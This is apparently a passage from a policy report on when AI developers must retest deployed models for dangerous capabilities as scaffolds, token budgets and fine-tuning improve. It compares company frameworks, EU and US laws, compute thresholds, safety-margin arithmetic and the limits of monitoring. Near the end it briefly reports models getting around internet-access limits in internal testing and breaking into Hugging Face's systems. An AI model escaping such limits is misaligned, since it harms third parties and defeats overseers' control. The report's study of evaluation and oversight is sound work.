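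Under the policy, a model reached the next safety level if it could do the dangerous tasks immediately or with post-training techniques that cost less than 1% as much as its training. Those techniques included scaffolds, tools and prompts, but only the best ones Anthropic knew of at the time. The January test in the invented case could therefore have been correct under the policy, even though the March scaffold made the model dangerous.

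Anthropic also deliberately made its tests of autonomous abilities easy to pass. It counted a task as passed if the model succeeded at least once in ten tries, because it expected that a 10% success rate could easily be raised. A model with exactly a 10% success rate on a task would pass about 65% of the time (1 − 0.9^10), so the rule would still miss about a third of such tasks.

One clause covered the situation in the invented case. If Anthropic learned that it had failed to draw out a deployed model's full abilities, and that the model could pass the dangerous-capability tests, it would stop offering the model to new customers and check existing uses for serious risks. It expected to rarely have to withdraw the model altogether, because its tests were meant to leave a buffer equal to a sixfold increase in effective compute.

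In October 2024, about a year after setting the three-month interval, Anthropic extended it to six months, saying the shorter interval had led its teams to test often rather than well. It also replaced the 1% figure and the sixfold buffer with requirements that evaluators match the effort they expected from potential attackers and informally estimate future gains.

In its public log of changes to the policy, Anthropic (2026) also lists where it fell short in that first year. It finished its latest evaluations three days late. Some of them lacked basic techniques such as chain-of-thought prompting or taking the best of several answers, and the tests in one domain were not designed to establish the sixfold buffer. Anthropic judged the risk of substantial under-elicitation to be low, but the missing techniques were among the oldest and cheapest to run, which suggests that a strict elicitation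 standard does not guarantee strong elicitation.

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) set out the six-month rule in the most detail. New and existing models first went through a preliminary assessment. A full assessment followed if automated tests in risky domains showed at least a fourfold increase in effective compute, or if six months' worth of fine-tuning and other elicitation methods had accumulated. A footnote listed better prompts and agent scaffolds among those methods. Anthropic measured the accumulation in calendar time because it could not measure the gains themselves.

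The elicitation standard was also demanding. Anthropic had to assume that attackers could bypass its safeguards or steal the weights, so it would test versions without safety training. It would consider the scaffolds, fine-tuning and expert prompting that a realistic attacker could use. To keep its existing safeguards, it had to show that the model was unlikely to reach a threshold "absent surprising advances in widely accessible post-training enhancements". If it could not, it would act as though the model had crossed the threshold.

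Under this version, the March scaffold would have counted towards the six months but would not have started a new assessment by itself. The six months would have ended in July, and Anthropic aimed to finish testing within about a month after that. Its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, could have ordered an earlier assessment. Land's ARC-AGI-2 system raised the score by 20 points within weeks of GPT-5.2's release, which shows that scores can rise substantially in much less than six months.

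Anthropic rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) in February 2026 and has revised it several times since. Version 3.4, which took effect in July, commits the company to publishing a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report presents evidence about the capabilities of all publicly deployed models and some internal ones, and assesses the overall risk. Between reports, Anthropic must publish a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed. It must also do so within 30 days of finding that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds.

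The new schedule is better in one respect, because Anthropic must review every public model at least twice a year, whether or not anyone has noticed an improvement. In the hypothetical case, the next report would be due by July. The report must present evaluations and their results, but the policy does not expressly require Anthropic to repeat old tests with new scaffolds. The policy no longer lists accumulated elicitation gains as a trigger, includes the clause on under-elicited models, or sets a detailed elicitation standard like the one in version 2.2. Neither the March scaffold nor the April budget would clearly require an extra analysis, because Anthropic would not be releasing a new model.

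One threshold in the new policy does depend on how people run a model. Anthropic would consider AI research automated if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. A larger token budget could therefore help a model reach the threshold, but only within that cost limit. The alternative test is whether AI progress has doubled in speed, plausibly in part because of automated research. This test would also capture the effects of better scaffolds, but only once they sped up overall progress.

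The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision, as they did under version 2.2. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must also approve a report if Anthropic's case relies heavily on the argument that its models add little to the risk that other companies' models pose. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research group GovAI, welcomes the greater transparency but notes that the policy still relies largely on self-reporting. It also considers it better for the company to be honest about constraints than to make commitments it would not keep.

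### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's first framework, from December 2023, called for tests whenever effective compute more than doubled or the company made a major algorithmic breakthrough. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) dropped this rule. The company explained that advances in reasoning could now "unlock new capabilities without as much training", so it was releasing better models more often and needed tests that could keep up. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the AI Lab Watch blog, describes the resulting plan as cheap "Scalable Evaluations" with less frequent, more rigorous "Deep Dives".

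OpenAI's 2025 framework applies to any new or updated deployment that could plausibly reach a capability threshold not already covered by the company's safeguards. This can include adding a significant feature to an existing model, offering fine-tuning, or releasing the weights. The framework sets no fixed interval for retesting. OpenAI aims to test with the best scaffolds available, at the highest settings and on a version of the model that rarely refuses. But it treats the result of any one-time elicitation as a lower bound on the model's capabilities, because scaffolds and elicitation methods keep improving.

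Barnett and Thiergart reached the same conclusion about evaluations in general, and OpenAI deserves credit for including it in a company policy. OpenAI promises to follow changes in elicitation techniques and reassess its evaluations as needed. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* likewise reports that the company can reopen an assessment when new data appears. The March scaffold could therefore prompt a reassessment, but no rule sets how large the gain must be or how soon OpenAI must respond. The April budget increase would also be grounds for reassessment if OpenAI considered it a significant change to the deployment.

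Some of OpenAI's thresholds already take into account the tools a model can use. Its "Critical" level for cybersecurity, the higher of two, refers to what a "tool-augmented model" can do without human intervention. Better tools could therefore move a system across the threshold without any change to the model's weights. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends what to do, OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the process.

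In August 2026 OpenAI applied the framework to GPT-6 Astra, which it had not yet released. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) describes how a few days of evaluations, together with expert assessments, led the company to conclude that it could not rule out Critical capabilities. It announced this the next day. The case shows that OpenAI can act quickly on new results and does not wait for proof that a model has crossed a threshold. But Astra was a new model that OpenAI was still testing, so the case provides little evidence about how quickly the company would notice a gain in a model it had already released.

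Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework changed in a similar way. The first version, from May 2024, aimed to test models after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress. The September 2025 version instead calls for a risk assessment when the company first releases a new frontier model. Later versions of that model need another assessment if they have meaningful new capabilities or perform materially better. Google DeepMind tries to give models suitable scaffolding during tests, so that the results also reflect the systems people are likely to build. Its internal governance bodies decide how to respond when a model approaches a threshold.

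| Company | Early trigger | Later trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2023: fourfold growth in effective compute, and every three months. 2024: the interval becomes six months of accumulated enhancements | 2026: a Risk Report every three to six months, and an extra analysis for a significantly more capable or riskier model |
| OpenAI | 2023: more than twofold growth in effective compute, or a major algorithmic breakthrough | 2025: a new or updated deployment that could plausibly reach a threshold not yet covered |
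| Google DeepMind | 2024: sixfold growth in effective compute, and every three months of fine-tuning progress | 2025: a new frontier model, or a later version with meaningful new capabilities or materially better performance |

All three companies have replaced a numerical threshold for growth in compute with a judgement about capability. One good reason is that effective compute is hard to measure when much of the improvement comes after pre-training, as Anthropic acknowledged when it resorted to counting months. Another is that a judgement about capability can account for a scaffold that a compute figure would miss. But a company can only judge a gain it has noticed, whereas a fixed date prompts a new test even if no one has noticed a gain.

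Numerical rules also make missed commitments visible. Anthropic could report that it was three days late in 2024 because it had promised tests every three months. A promise to reassess a model "as needed" sets no deadline against which to measure a delay.

### How much the company policies commit anyone to do

This loss of precision is part of a wider pattern of shortcomings in companies' safety frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that matched the best of the twelve on every criterion would have scored 54%.

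The researchers, from SaferAI, found that most companies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major decisions like pausing development. The frameworks often did not make clear who had the final say. The researchers also found that some revisions had weakened earlier commitments without a clear justification. Without a log of changes and reasons, outsiders cannot easily tell whether a revision is a sensible update or a weaker commitment. Anthropic publishes such a log, so its move from three months to six is easy to follow.

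Stelling and colleagues scored written commitments, and they caution that these may not match what companies do. Scoring also requires subjective judgement, and the benchmark came from earlier work by SaferAI. The finding about discretionary language therefore matters more than the exact percentages, and readers can check it in the frameworks themselves. The scores predate Anthropic's 2026 rewrite.

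According to their background discussion, better scaffolds or new methods of attack can make existing safeguards inadequate even if the model stays the same. A company that reviews its safeguards only when it changes the model would miss this.

### The European Union's rules

The EU's AI Act is the only law discussed here with detailed guidance on changes that don't alter a model's weights. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. Developers of such models must assess and reduce those risks, whether or not they sign the voluntary Code of Practice that the European Commission published in July 2025. They can show that they comply by following the code.

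The code's safety and security chapter requires a developer to submit a Model Report explaining why the model's risks are acceptable. The developer must update the report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined this explanation. Examples include material changes in the model's capabilities from further post-training, access to additional tools or more inference compute. If the developer makes such a change deliberately, it must finish updating the report before releasing the change to users.

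The April increase in token budget would therefore trigger an update if it materially changed what the model could do. The March scaffold is a less clear case because the developer did not make it. But the examples include developments that cast serious doubt on earlier evaluations, and a public scaffold that doubles the score seems to qualify. The duty depends on what the developer has reasonable grounds to believe, so a scaffold that nobody at the company has heard of might not trigger an update.

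The code also requires a developer to update the report at least every six months for its most capable models on the market. The developer can skip the update if the model's capabilities, tendencies and access to tools have not changed, or if a more capable model will replace it within a month. The first exception could be a weakness, since a developer who has not repeated the tests may not know whether the capabilities have changed.

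The code's elicitation standard also requires evaluators to use state-of-the-art methods, match what realistic attackers could elicit, and give the model scaffolds and tools equivalent to those it will have in use. The developer initially decides whether a change is material, but the Commission's AI Office receives the reports and can question that decision. The Office has been able to enforce the Act's duties for these models since August 2026.

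Different rules apply to outsiders who change a model. Under Commission guidelines, also from July 2025, someone who modifies a general-purpose model counts as the provider of a new model if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. If the modifier cannot find out how much compute the original training used, the cutoff is instead a third of the relevant legal threshold, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for a model with systemic risk.

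Almost none of the enhancements in the earlier sections would come close to this threshold. Fine-tuning took less than 0.02% of pre-training compute for s1, and about 10% even for Minerva. A new scaffold takes no training compute, so its developer would never become the model's provider under this rule, however much it improved the model. Someone who builds a product around a model may have other duties under the Act, depending mostly on what the product is for.

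The one-third rule is a sensible way to spare small companies from requirements written for large developers. But it also means that if an outsider makes a released model more dangerous, responsibility for reassessing it mostly stays with the original developer. If the model is open-weight, that developer may never learn of the change and could not reverse it.

### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting those used in later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Developers must publish a transparency report when they release a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework and follow it.

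SB 53 leaves large developers to decide when a modification is substantial and to explain in their frameworks how they decide. In the invented case, the March scaffold would not require a transparency report, because the developer has not released anything. The April budget increase would require one only if the developer's criteria or a court counted the change as a modification of the model. The law sets no general elicitation standard and no interval for retesting a released model. Large developers must review their frameworks at least once a year and regularly send summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use to the state.

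California's SB 53 can make company policies enforceable. Stelling and colleagues note that the state can fine a large developer up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, though it is legally unclear what counts as a violation. A company that promises tests every three months could then be fined for missing a deadline, while one that promises to reassess its models "when appropriate" would be much harder to fine. The law may therefore give companies a reason to be vague about when they will retest their models.

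In May, OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework, separate from its Preparedness Framework, to explain how its practices meet the requirements of SB 53 and the EU code. The company says the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of its approach and includes practices that go beyond the law. If so, some of its commitments may not be in the document that regulators can enforce.

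New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Amendments in 2026 brought it close to California's law, and its duties depend mainly on training compute, company size and the developer's own published framework. As in California, the treatment of a new scaffold for an unchanged model would therefore probably depend on how the developer defines a substantial modification.

### The argument that compute thresholds miss these gains

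The EU, California and New York laws all use training compute to decide which models to cover. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) compares the EU threshold with the 2023 US executive order, since revoked, and with the UK's voluntary approach. None of the thresholds includes inference compute, which is the compute used to run a model. The EU's Code of Practice lists an increase in inference compute as a possible reason to update a Model Report, but this duty applies only to models that the AI Act already covers. Ansari's conclusion that no existing regime attaches an obligation to inference is therefore too strong for the EU.

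Ord gives a rule of thumb for how far inference compute could carry a model past such a threshold. Expressed in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten,

effective compute = pre-training compute + 0.7 × increase in inference compute.

So a model trained with 10^24 FLOP and given 10,000 times the usual inference compute would perform like one trained with about 10^26.8 FLOP, which Ord rounds to 10^27. By the same rule, it would need only about 27 times the usual inference compute to match a model at the EU's threshold, and about 720 times to match one at California's. If an ordinary answer cost one cent, an answer using 720 times the compute would cost $7.20.

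These figures depend heavily on the factor of 0.7. Ord cites a range of 0.5 to 1, over which matching California's threshold would take between 100 and 10,000 times the usual amount. The rule also assumes that scores keep rising, but they leveled off on some of AISI's benchmarks. Ord warns against relying too much on such formulas because the benefit varies with the task.

That variation can make the problem worse, because someone who wants to cause harm doesn't need the model to improve at everything. Ord points out that a user could apply a 100,000-fold increase to only a few important tasks. This would be a small part of the model's total use, but it could raise performance on those tasks to the level of a much larger model.

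Ansari describes four further ways around a threshold, identified by Pistillo and Villalobos: fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing parts of existing models, expanding a model, and using more inference compute than would normally be efficient. The last needs no additional training compute, so a limit on training compute cannot detect it. Hooker objects more broadly that training compute has no stable relationship with risk. She argues that more compute does not always mean more danger, and that how people use a model can matter more than how its developer trained it.

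Some of the experiments described earlier support these critics. Hackenburg and colleagues' persuasion system and Riegler and colleagues' pipeline both got strong results from models far below the EU's threshold, though the persuasion system also needed GPT-4o. Neither system was a catastrophic threat.

Including inference compute in the threshold would be difficult because, unlike training compute, it depends on the user and the task. Ord says the present rules aim to regulate dangerous objects, whereas a threshold that included inference would have to regulate dangerous uses. He suggests keeping the high threshold and adding a lower one, perhaps 10^24 FLOP, for models whose post-training lets them benefit from large amounts of inference compute. That would cover more of the relevant models, but regulators would have to decide which kinds of post-training count.

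### Why thresholds may still work as a first filter

Defenders of compute thresholds mostly accept these limits. They argue that a regulator needs some way to pick out a few models for closer attention, and that training compute is a practical one. A developer can estimate it before the model has finished training and can be tested, and only a few companies can afford the largest training runs. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) proposed using compute as an initial filter, then using capability tests to determine what safeguards a model needs.

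According to Ansari, Pistillo and other co-authors take a similar position in a later work, arguing that thresholds are useful if regulators combine them with capability evaluations and monitoring after release. Erben and colleagues propose a detailed method for measuring and updating the EU's threshold, but they limit it to training and leave enforcement at the inference stage as an open problem. Ansari concludes that thresholds are necessary but not sufficient.

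The critics and defenders of training-compute thresholds are partly answering different questions. A threshold can help decide which developers must test their models at all, but it is nearly useless for deciding when they must test again, because a model's training compute stays the same when someone builds a better scaffold or raises the token budget. A threshold that works well for the first purpose therefore needs a separate trigger for re-evaluation, such as the ones in the EU code.

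A threshold fails as a filter when enhancement makes a model below it dangerous. How often this happens is uncertain. The evidence from AISI is mildly reassuring, since newer and generally stronger models gained more from each additional token on cyber tasks. If that holds more widely, the greatest dangers will usually appear first in systems built on models that the thresholds already cover. But a fixed threshold becomes less reliable over time, as developers learn to train more capable models with less compute and outsiders can distil those models into smaller ones.

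EU law partly addresses this. Its 10^25 FLOP threshold creates only a presumption of systemic risk, and the Commission can also designate a model below it as posing that risk. The Commission can consider the model's results on capability tests and the tools it can use, so a small model that became dangerous with a new scaffold could in principle come under the Act, if someone first showed the Commission that the gain was real.

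Regulators could also impose duties on the use of models. Ansari rates 20 ways to do this, including monitoring, and finds that some commercial technology already exists for 15 of them. None would be adequate against a government that runs the model itself, and fine-tuning can remove controls built into the weights. These are largely one researcher's ratings, though a second person checked seven and agreed exactly on five. The ratings suggest that rules on use could work reasonably well for models accessed through a cooperative company's service, but much less well for open-weight models running on private machines.

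## How large a safety margin to keep and when to test again

A rule that requires a new test after a "material" change doesn't settle how far below the threshold a model should score at release, or how long anyone can rely on that score. In 2023 Davidson and colleagues made three proposals that bear on this:

1. Evaluators should test a model with the best enhancements available, so that the score reflects what people can already do with it.
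2. Developers should keep a safety margin, because later enhancements may raise the score. They would bring in protective measures at a lower level of capability than the one they consider dangerous, for example by lowering the success rate that counts as passing a task or the number of tasks a model must pass.
3. Developers should watch how people use a released model. They could then stop a risky enhancement by restricting features or limiting how often a customer can call the model.

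Davidson and colleagues say that good monitoring might reduce the need for a large safety margin and exhaustive testing, because a developer who sees a dangerous enhancement in use can still act.

### Anthropic's margin in 2023

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, which Anthropic has since replaced, put numbers on its safety margin. It listed five sample tasks for testing whether a model could act on its own, each of which would take an expert two to eight hours. A model passed a task if it succeeded in one of ten tries. To be cautious, the policy treated the threshold as met once a model passed half the tasks.

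With five tasks, a model has to pass three to meet the threshold. A model with a 10% chance of success on every try does so about 77% of the time, so the rule would usually flag a model that fails nine tries in ten. It would almost certainly (99%) flag a model with a 20% chance on every try, and would flag one with a 5% chance about a third of the time.

Luck plays a large part in these results. In an example protocol for testing autonomous abilities, METR (2024) argued against rules that depend on a single success, because they are noisy and give developers a reason to rerun the test until they get the result they want. In the five-task example, if a model with a 5% chance of success on every try triggered the alarm once, it would avoid triggering it on a second test about two times in three. METR instead averaged the success rate over all runs and added the safety margin afterwards. The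 evaluator adjusts the score for the gains she expects from more training or more months of elicitation, then compares the adjusted score with the threshold.

Anthropic's sixfold buffer in effective compute could also leave little room for enhancements. If a larger training run had used up the fourfold increase allowed between tests, only a factor of 1.5 would have remained for better scaffolds and tools. Anthropic planned to track effective compute with measures such as how well a model predicts a test set of text. A new scaffold doesn't change that measure, so Anthropic had to rely on the tests it promised every three months to detect gains from scaffolds.

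### How long a margin lasts

The two examples below are illustrations with invented numbers, and do not describe any real model.

In the first, an evaluator runs a model once on each of 200 dangerous-capability tasks. It succeeds on 60 of them, a score of 30%, and the threshold is 50%. The margin appears to be 20 points, but the model may have been unlucky. For a score *s* on *n* tasks, the standard error is

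√(*s*(1 − *s*) / *n*) = √(0.3 × 0.7 / 200) ≈ 3.2 points.

A one-sided 95% limit lies 1.645 standard errors above the score, which is 5.3 points here. The evaluator can therefore be reasonably confident only that the true success rate is below about 35.3%, and 14.7 points remain. If enhancements add *g* points a month, the margin lasts

14.7 / *g* months.

Gains of 2 points a month use it up in about seven months, and gains of 4 points a month in under four.

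The next test has to start earlier than that. METR considers a month a reasonable time for a full evaluation. If the developer needs another month to put safeguards in place, it should start testing after about five months at the slower rate and less than two at the faster one. A developer that tests every six months and expects gains of 4 points a month needs a margin of 24 points for growth alone. With 200 tasks and this threshold, it should act on any score above about 21%, before allowing for the time testing takes.

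The deduction of 5.3 points assumes that the tasks are independent. If the 200 tasks fall into 20 groups of ten similar tasks, a model that solves one task in a group will tend to solve the others. With a correlation of 0.3 within each group, the 200 tasks provide about as much information as 54 independent ones. The deduction then rises to about 10 points, and the rest of the margin lasts less than five months at 2 points a month. METR advises running every task again if the error range still includes the threshold. This reduces the effect of luck in individual runs, but it doesn't make up for a narrow choice of tasks.

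In the second example, the developer measures its margin in effective compute. If the margin is a factor *M*, and enhancements multiply effective compute by *r* each year, the margin lasts

log *M* / log *r* years.

A margin of 4 lasts about 15 months if enhancements add a factor of 3 a year, and about seven months if they add a factor of 10. Doubling the time requires squaring the margin, so a developer that wanted 14 months at the faster rate would need a margin of about 16.

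The tenfold rate is the central estimate by Lifland and colleagues, who give a range of fourfold to fortyfold a year. A fourfold margin would last 12 months at the low end of that range and four and a half months at the high end. A developer could use these rough estimates to conclude that a fourfold margin probably won't last for years, but not to choose a date for the next test.

### Where the calculation breaks down

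Both examples assume steady growth, but some of the largest gains came all at once. Two settings added 25 points to GPT-5.6 Sol's score on ARC-AGI-3, and a similar gain on dangerous tasks would use up the 14.7 points immediately. Suppose the average gain of 2 points a month comes from 24-point jumps that arrive at random times, about once a year. A jump then has a 22% chance of arriving within three months and a 46% chance of arriving within the seven months that a developer relying on the average would wait before testing again.

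Past rates of improvement may not continue either. Davidson and colleagues suspect that majority voting and choosing the best of several answers give one-time gains, because there may not be a much better way to choose. They expect more gains from new tools, better fine-tuning data and better agent designs.

A rate measured in one field can also be badly wrong in another. In experiments by McFadyen and colleagues, larger token budgets added almost 12 points in expert mathematics but only 0.3 in software repair. Rates can also change between generations of models. METR's protocol from March 2024 recommended a budget of at least twice the cost of human labour, partly because agents at that time generally made poor use of much larger budgets. AISI has since found that performance on cyber ranges keeps improving up to 100 million tokens.

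The size of the margin in points is a poor measure of risk, because risk does not rise in proportion to the score. METR's tasks are mostly routine steps that a dangerous agent would have to chain together. If a plan needs 12 such steps and the agent cannot retry any of them, raising its success rate per step from 30% to 50% raises its chance of completing the plan from almost nothing to 0.02%. An increase from 80% to 95% raises it from 7% to 54%. When one success in many attempts is enough, even a low success rate can be dangerous. With 100 independent attempts, a 1% success rate gives a 63% chance of at least one success. A margin of 14.7 points below a 50% threshold could therefore be more than enough for the 12-step plan but useless if the agent needs to succeed only once in many attempts.

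METR therefore expects most of the uncertainty to be about whether the threshold is in the right place, so the sampling error is the least doubtful part of the first example.

The evaluator's elicitation affects how much of the margin is left. If she used a simple scaffold and a public one would add 10 points, only 4.7 of the 14.7 points remain, or a little over two months at 2 points a month. If she built an excellent scaffold herself, her score already includes some of the gains that outsiders have yet to discover. Subtracting a growth rate measured from a bare model would then count those gains twice. METR considers elicitation good enough if another team could not "rapidly and predictably" improve the score. An evaluator who meets that standard has a better case for a small margin, at least for the next few months.

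### What should start a new test

Nobody can reliably predict when a safety margin will run out, so developers need signals other than the date to tell them when to test again. The table compares four kinds of re-evaluation trigger.

| Trigger | What it misses | What a false alarm costs |
|---|---|---|
| Calendar: a fixed date | A jump soon after a test, until the next date | A full round of testing that finds nothing new |
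| Change to the system: a larger token budget or a new tool in the developer's product | Scaffolds and fine-tuning by outsiders | A delay to a product update, which adds up if the developer makes many |
| Outside result: a published method that scores much higher | Methods that people keep private or never try on dangerous tasks | A short check of whether the method works on those tasks |
| Incident: serious harm or a near miss involving the model | Any gain that has not yet had a visible effect | An investigation, and perhaps an unnecessary suspension of the service |

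*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) describes a workshop on models that estimate the likelihood and severity of harm from AI. The participants did not agree on how often to update these risk models, but they generally agreed that updates should follow new evidence as well as a fixed schedule. A significantly more capable AI model, a new kind of attack or a new evaluation result could each prompt an update. With a schedule alone, updates may come too late when conditions change quickly and may waste effort when little has changed.

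The workshop also proposed recording the assumptions behind each estimate, which would suit capability tests well. A developer could write down that its January result assumes that no public scaffold beats its own by more than 5 points, and that no attacker will spend more than $100 on an attempt. If someone then publishes a scaffold that scores 20 points higher than the developer's, the developer knows which results to revisit.

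A developer can most easily catch changes to its own system, because it decides when to make them and can test first. Results published by others are probably the most useful warning of a sudden gain elsewhere. Most published improvements won't matter for dangerous tasks, but checking one takes much less work than a full evaluation.

Incidents provide strong evidence, but often too late. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) cites a case from this summer in which OpenAI's models got around limits on internet access during internal testing and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR and Redwood Research then spent six days investigating at OpenAI's offices but could not query the model involved.

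Charnock and colleagues want independent evaluators to work inside AI companies continuously, with much the same access as employees. Serious incidents and material changes would prompt targeted investigations. They see periodic reviews, with follow-ups after such events, as a temporary substitute. Their proposal addresses risks from companies' internal use of AI, but evaluators with this access might also see a better scaffold or a larger budget before customers do. They still would not see what outsiders build privately.

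A developer can also adjust its testing schedule as it learns how fast capabilities are rising. Stelling and colleagues quote a company framework under which the company "may" test more often, or lower the score that triggers an alert, if progress makes its buffer inadequate. This is a sensible response to an uncertain growth rate, but the quoted passage does not commit the company to it. Stelling and colleagues also ask for more detail on how the company made sure its buffer was large enough.

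### Whether frequent testing is worth the cost

METR designed its protocol to cost less than $2 million and take less than a month. Ten evaluations a year would cost up to $20 million, and METR thought that spending much more than this could strain the budgets of the smallest frontier developers.

At that price, testing every six months costs up to $4 million a year, and a sudden gain goes unnoticed for three months on average, not counting the month of testing. Testing every three months costs up to $8 million and halves the average delay to six weeks. Monthly testing costs up to $24 million and cuts it to about two weeks, so each week of delay removed costs more than before. Since each round takes a month, evaluators would also be testing constantly, with little time to improve the tests. Anthropic gave a similar reason when it lengthened its testing interval from three months to six.

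METR's experiment is the best evidence for testing less often. After OpenAI had tuned GPT-4 as an agent, METR's further work added only 8 points, which could be due to chance. The 14.7-point margin in the first example would cover that gain, but not quite the roughly 16 points at the top of the error range. In its protocol, METR says that if a developer tries for a month and can't elicit much more, this is "moderately good evidence" that nobody else will make huge gains without a large effort. It adds that the team may have missed a simple trick, and that progress in the field could make the same gains much easier later.

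METR's result therefore supports a modest margin for the first few months after strong elicitation. It gives weaker support for leaving a model untested for a year, because the experiment measured what one team could add with the methods available at the time and could not measure how quickly new methods would appear.

Frequent testing also achieves little if evaluators repeat the same test, because with the same weights, scaffold and budget, the score will change only by chance. A new test is useful when it includes methods that have appeared since the last one. Most of the expense may then be the researchers' time rather than computation.

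It therefore seems better to run a cheap monthly screen with the best new public methods, followed by a full evaluation if the screen finds something, than to run full evaluations frequently. Ten runs on each of AISI's 71 cyber tasks would cost about $7,100 in total, so twelve such screens a year would cost about $85,000 in computation, or roughly 4% of METR's limit for a single full evaluation. A full evaluation should still take place at a fixed maximum interval, because some of the methods in use aren't public.

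Frequent screens also produce more false alarms. If each monthly screen has a 5% chance of a false alarm and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one in a year is 46%. The developer should therefore investigate a single alarm before withdrawing anything. METR recommends much the same for its full protocol, where a worrying score would often mean pausing the planned release or training run while evaluators build better tests. METR warns that a developer under commercial pressure could design the new tests to produce the answer it wants, and suggests that independent experts, and the public where possible, should scrutinise them.

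### Why open weights need a larger margin

A developer that keeps control of its model can restrict or withdraw it if the next test goes badly, so the margin only has to last until the developer has completed that test and acted on the result. If it tests every six months and needs two more months to run the test and add safeguards, gains of 2 points a month require a margin of 16 points, plus the allowance for sampling error.

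Neither is possible once the weights are public, because nobody can recall the copies. The margin then has to cover every enhancement anyone will ever apply to the model. METR says that a decision to release weights should account for fine-tuning that others might do later, and Lifland and colleagues say the same of post-training enhancements in general.

If gains continue at a constant rate, no margin is large enough. They may slow down, but even then the requirement can be severe. Suppose that enhancements add 24 points in the first year and half as much in each later year as in the year before. The total approaches

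24 + 12 + 6 + 3 + … = 48 points.

With a 50% threshold, only 2 points would remain for the model's score at release and the sampling error together. To stay within 2 points on a 200-task test, the model would have to fail every task, because a single success would put the 95% limit at about 2.4%. These numbers are also invented, and the example assumes a ceiling on the total gain that nobody has measured.

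A developer can reduce the uncertainty by trying more of the possible enhancements before release, as OpenAI did when it fine-tuned gpt-oss for dangerous tasks. It could also offer the model through an API for some months first and see what outsiders achieve with it. Either way, the developer measures some of the unknown future gain while it can still decide against releasing the weights.

The danger of a given capability can also fall over time. Anthropic's 2023 policy allowed a model's safeguards to be weakened later if, for example, defences against biological or cyber attacks had improved. But Anthropic refused to treat other companies' dangerous models as a reason to relax, because it feared a race to the bottom. OpenAI did take rival open-weight models into account when it assessed gpt-oss.

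Theft creates the same problem for a closed model. In 2023 Anthropic acknowledged a small risk that a model at its next safety level, if stolen, could later be enhanced enough to survive and spread by itself, because the size of future enhancements is hard to estimate. A margin meant to last only until the next test therefore also depends on how well the developer protects the weights.

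## Why it is hard to notice that a deployed model has become more capable

A capability gain in a deployed model can go unnoticed because nobody examines the set-up that produced it, or because a test fails to show it. Better monitoring helps only with the first problem. An evaluator with full access to a model can still miss a large improvement if the test is too small, too easy or open to cheating.

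### What each party can see

Suppose a customer builds a new scaffold around a model and calls it through the developer's API. Each request contains the prompt, the tool descriptions and the results of earlier tool calls, so the developer's servers receive a record of much of what the scaffold does. They do not receive the scaffold's code, and the developer usually cannot tell how the customer chooses among, say, ten answers from the model, or how well the finished system works.

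A developer may also decide not to combine the information it has. In a 2026 study of how people use AI agents, Anthropic analysed individual tool calls on its public API and did not try to infer its customers' agent architectures. That is a sensible way to study thousands of customers, but it can miss the benefit of a scaffold, which often comes from how the calls work together.

Some systems combine models from several companies. Land's ARC-AGI-2 system used models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and none of the three could have reconstructed the whole system from its own records.

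Those records also expire. Ansari reports that OpenAI keeps its abuse-monitoring logs for 30 days by default, and that some customers can have their content excluded. Google's standard period is 90 days. If a developer learns in March about a scaffold that customers have used since January, the records of the earliest requests may already have been deleted.

The table summarises what each party can normally see.

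| Who | The scaffold | Token use | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer, through its own API | Prompts, tool descriptions and tool calls, but not the customer's code | Every request on an account | Everything done on its own service |
| Cloud company that serves the model | Requests that pass through it, though the customer may own the detailed logs | Every request it bills | Everything done on its own service |
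| Cloud company that only rents out chips | Normally nothing | Chip-hours and power, not tokens | Chip-hours and power, not the training data |
| Regulator | What companies report | What companies report | What companies report |
| Outside researcher | What people publish | The researcher's own runs | What people publish |
| Anyone, when open weights run on private machines | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |

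A regulator could ask for more, but Ansari points out that monitoring individual requests is more like communications surveillance than financial reporting. Whether privacy laws allow detailed enough monitoring is unresolved, and the answer differs between countries.

Outside researchers see more when a developer cooperates. For a test of GPT-5.6 Sol in June, METR (2026) received the model's raw reasoning, whereas OpenAI's ordinary customers get only summaries. In return, METR had to let OpenAI review and approve its post. METR says the review changed none of its conclusions, but warns readers not to treat the arrangement as formal oversight.

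### What monitoring technology can do

Of the 20 methods in Ansari's survey, six are for monitoring, seven for verifying that the monitoring data are true, and seven for enforcing limits. The technology for 15 of them is already in commercial use. Two more could follow within about three years, two need further research, and one is speculative. He bases these ratings on the products of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, with a lighter review of Amazon's.

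A monitoring method counts here as "in commercial use" if a major provider sells a product that uses it, even if a regulator could not rely on it. Four of the six methods are in commercial use: counting tokens, counting reasoning and cached tokens separately, recording which region served a request, and linking requests to an account. These show who used a model and how much, but a tenfold rise in token use could come from a better scaffold, a harder task or more customers.

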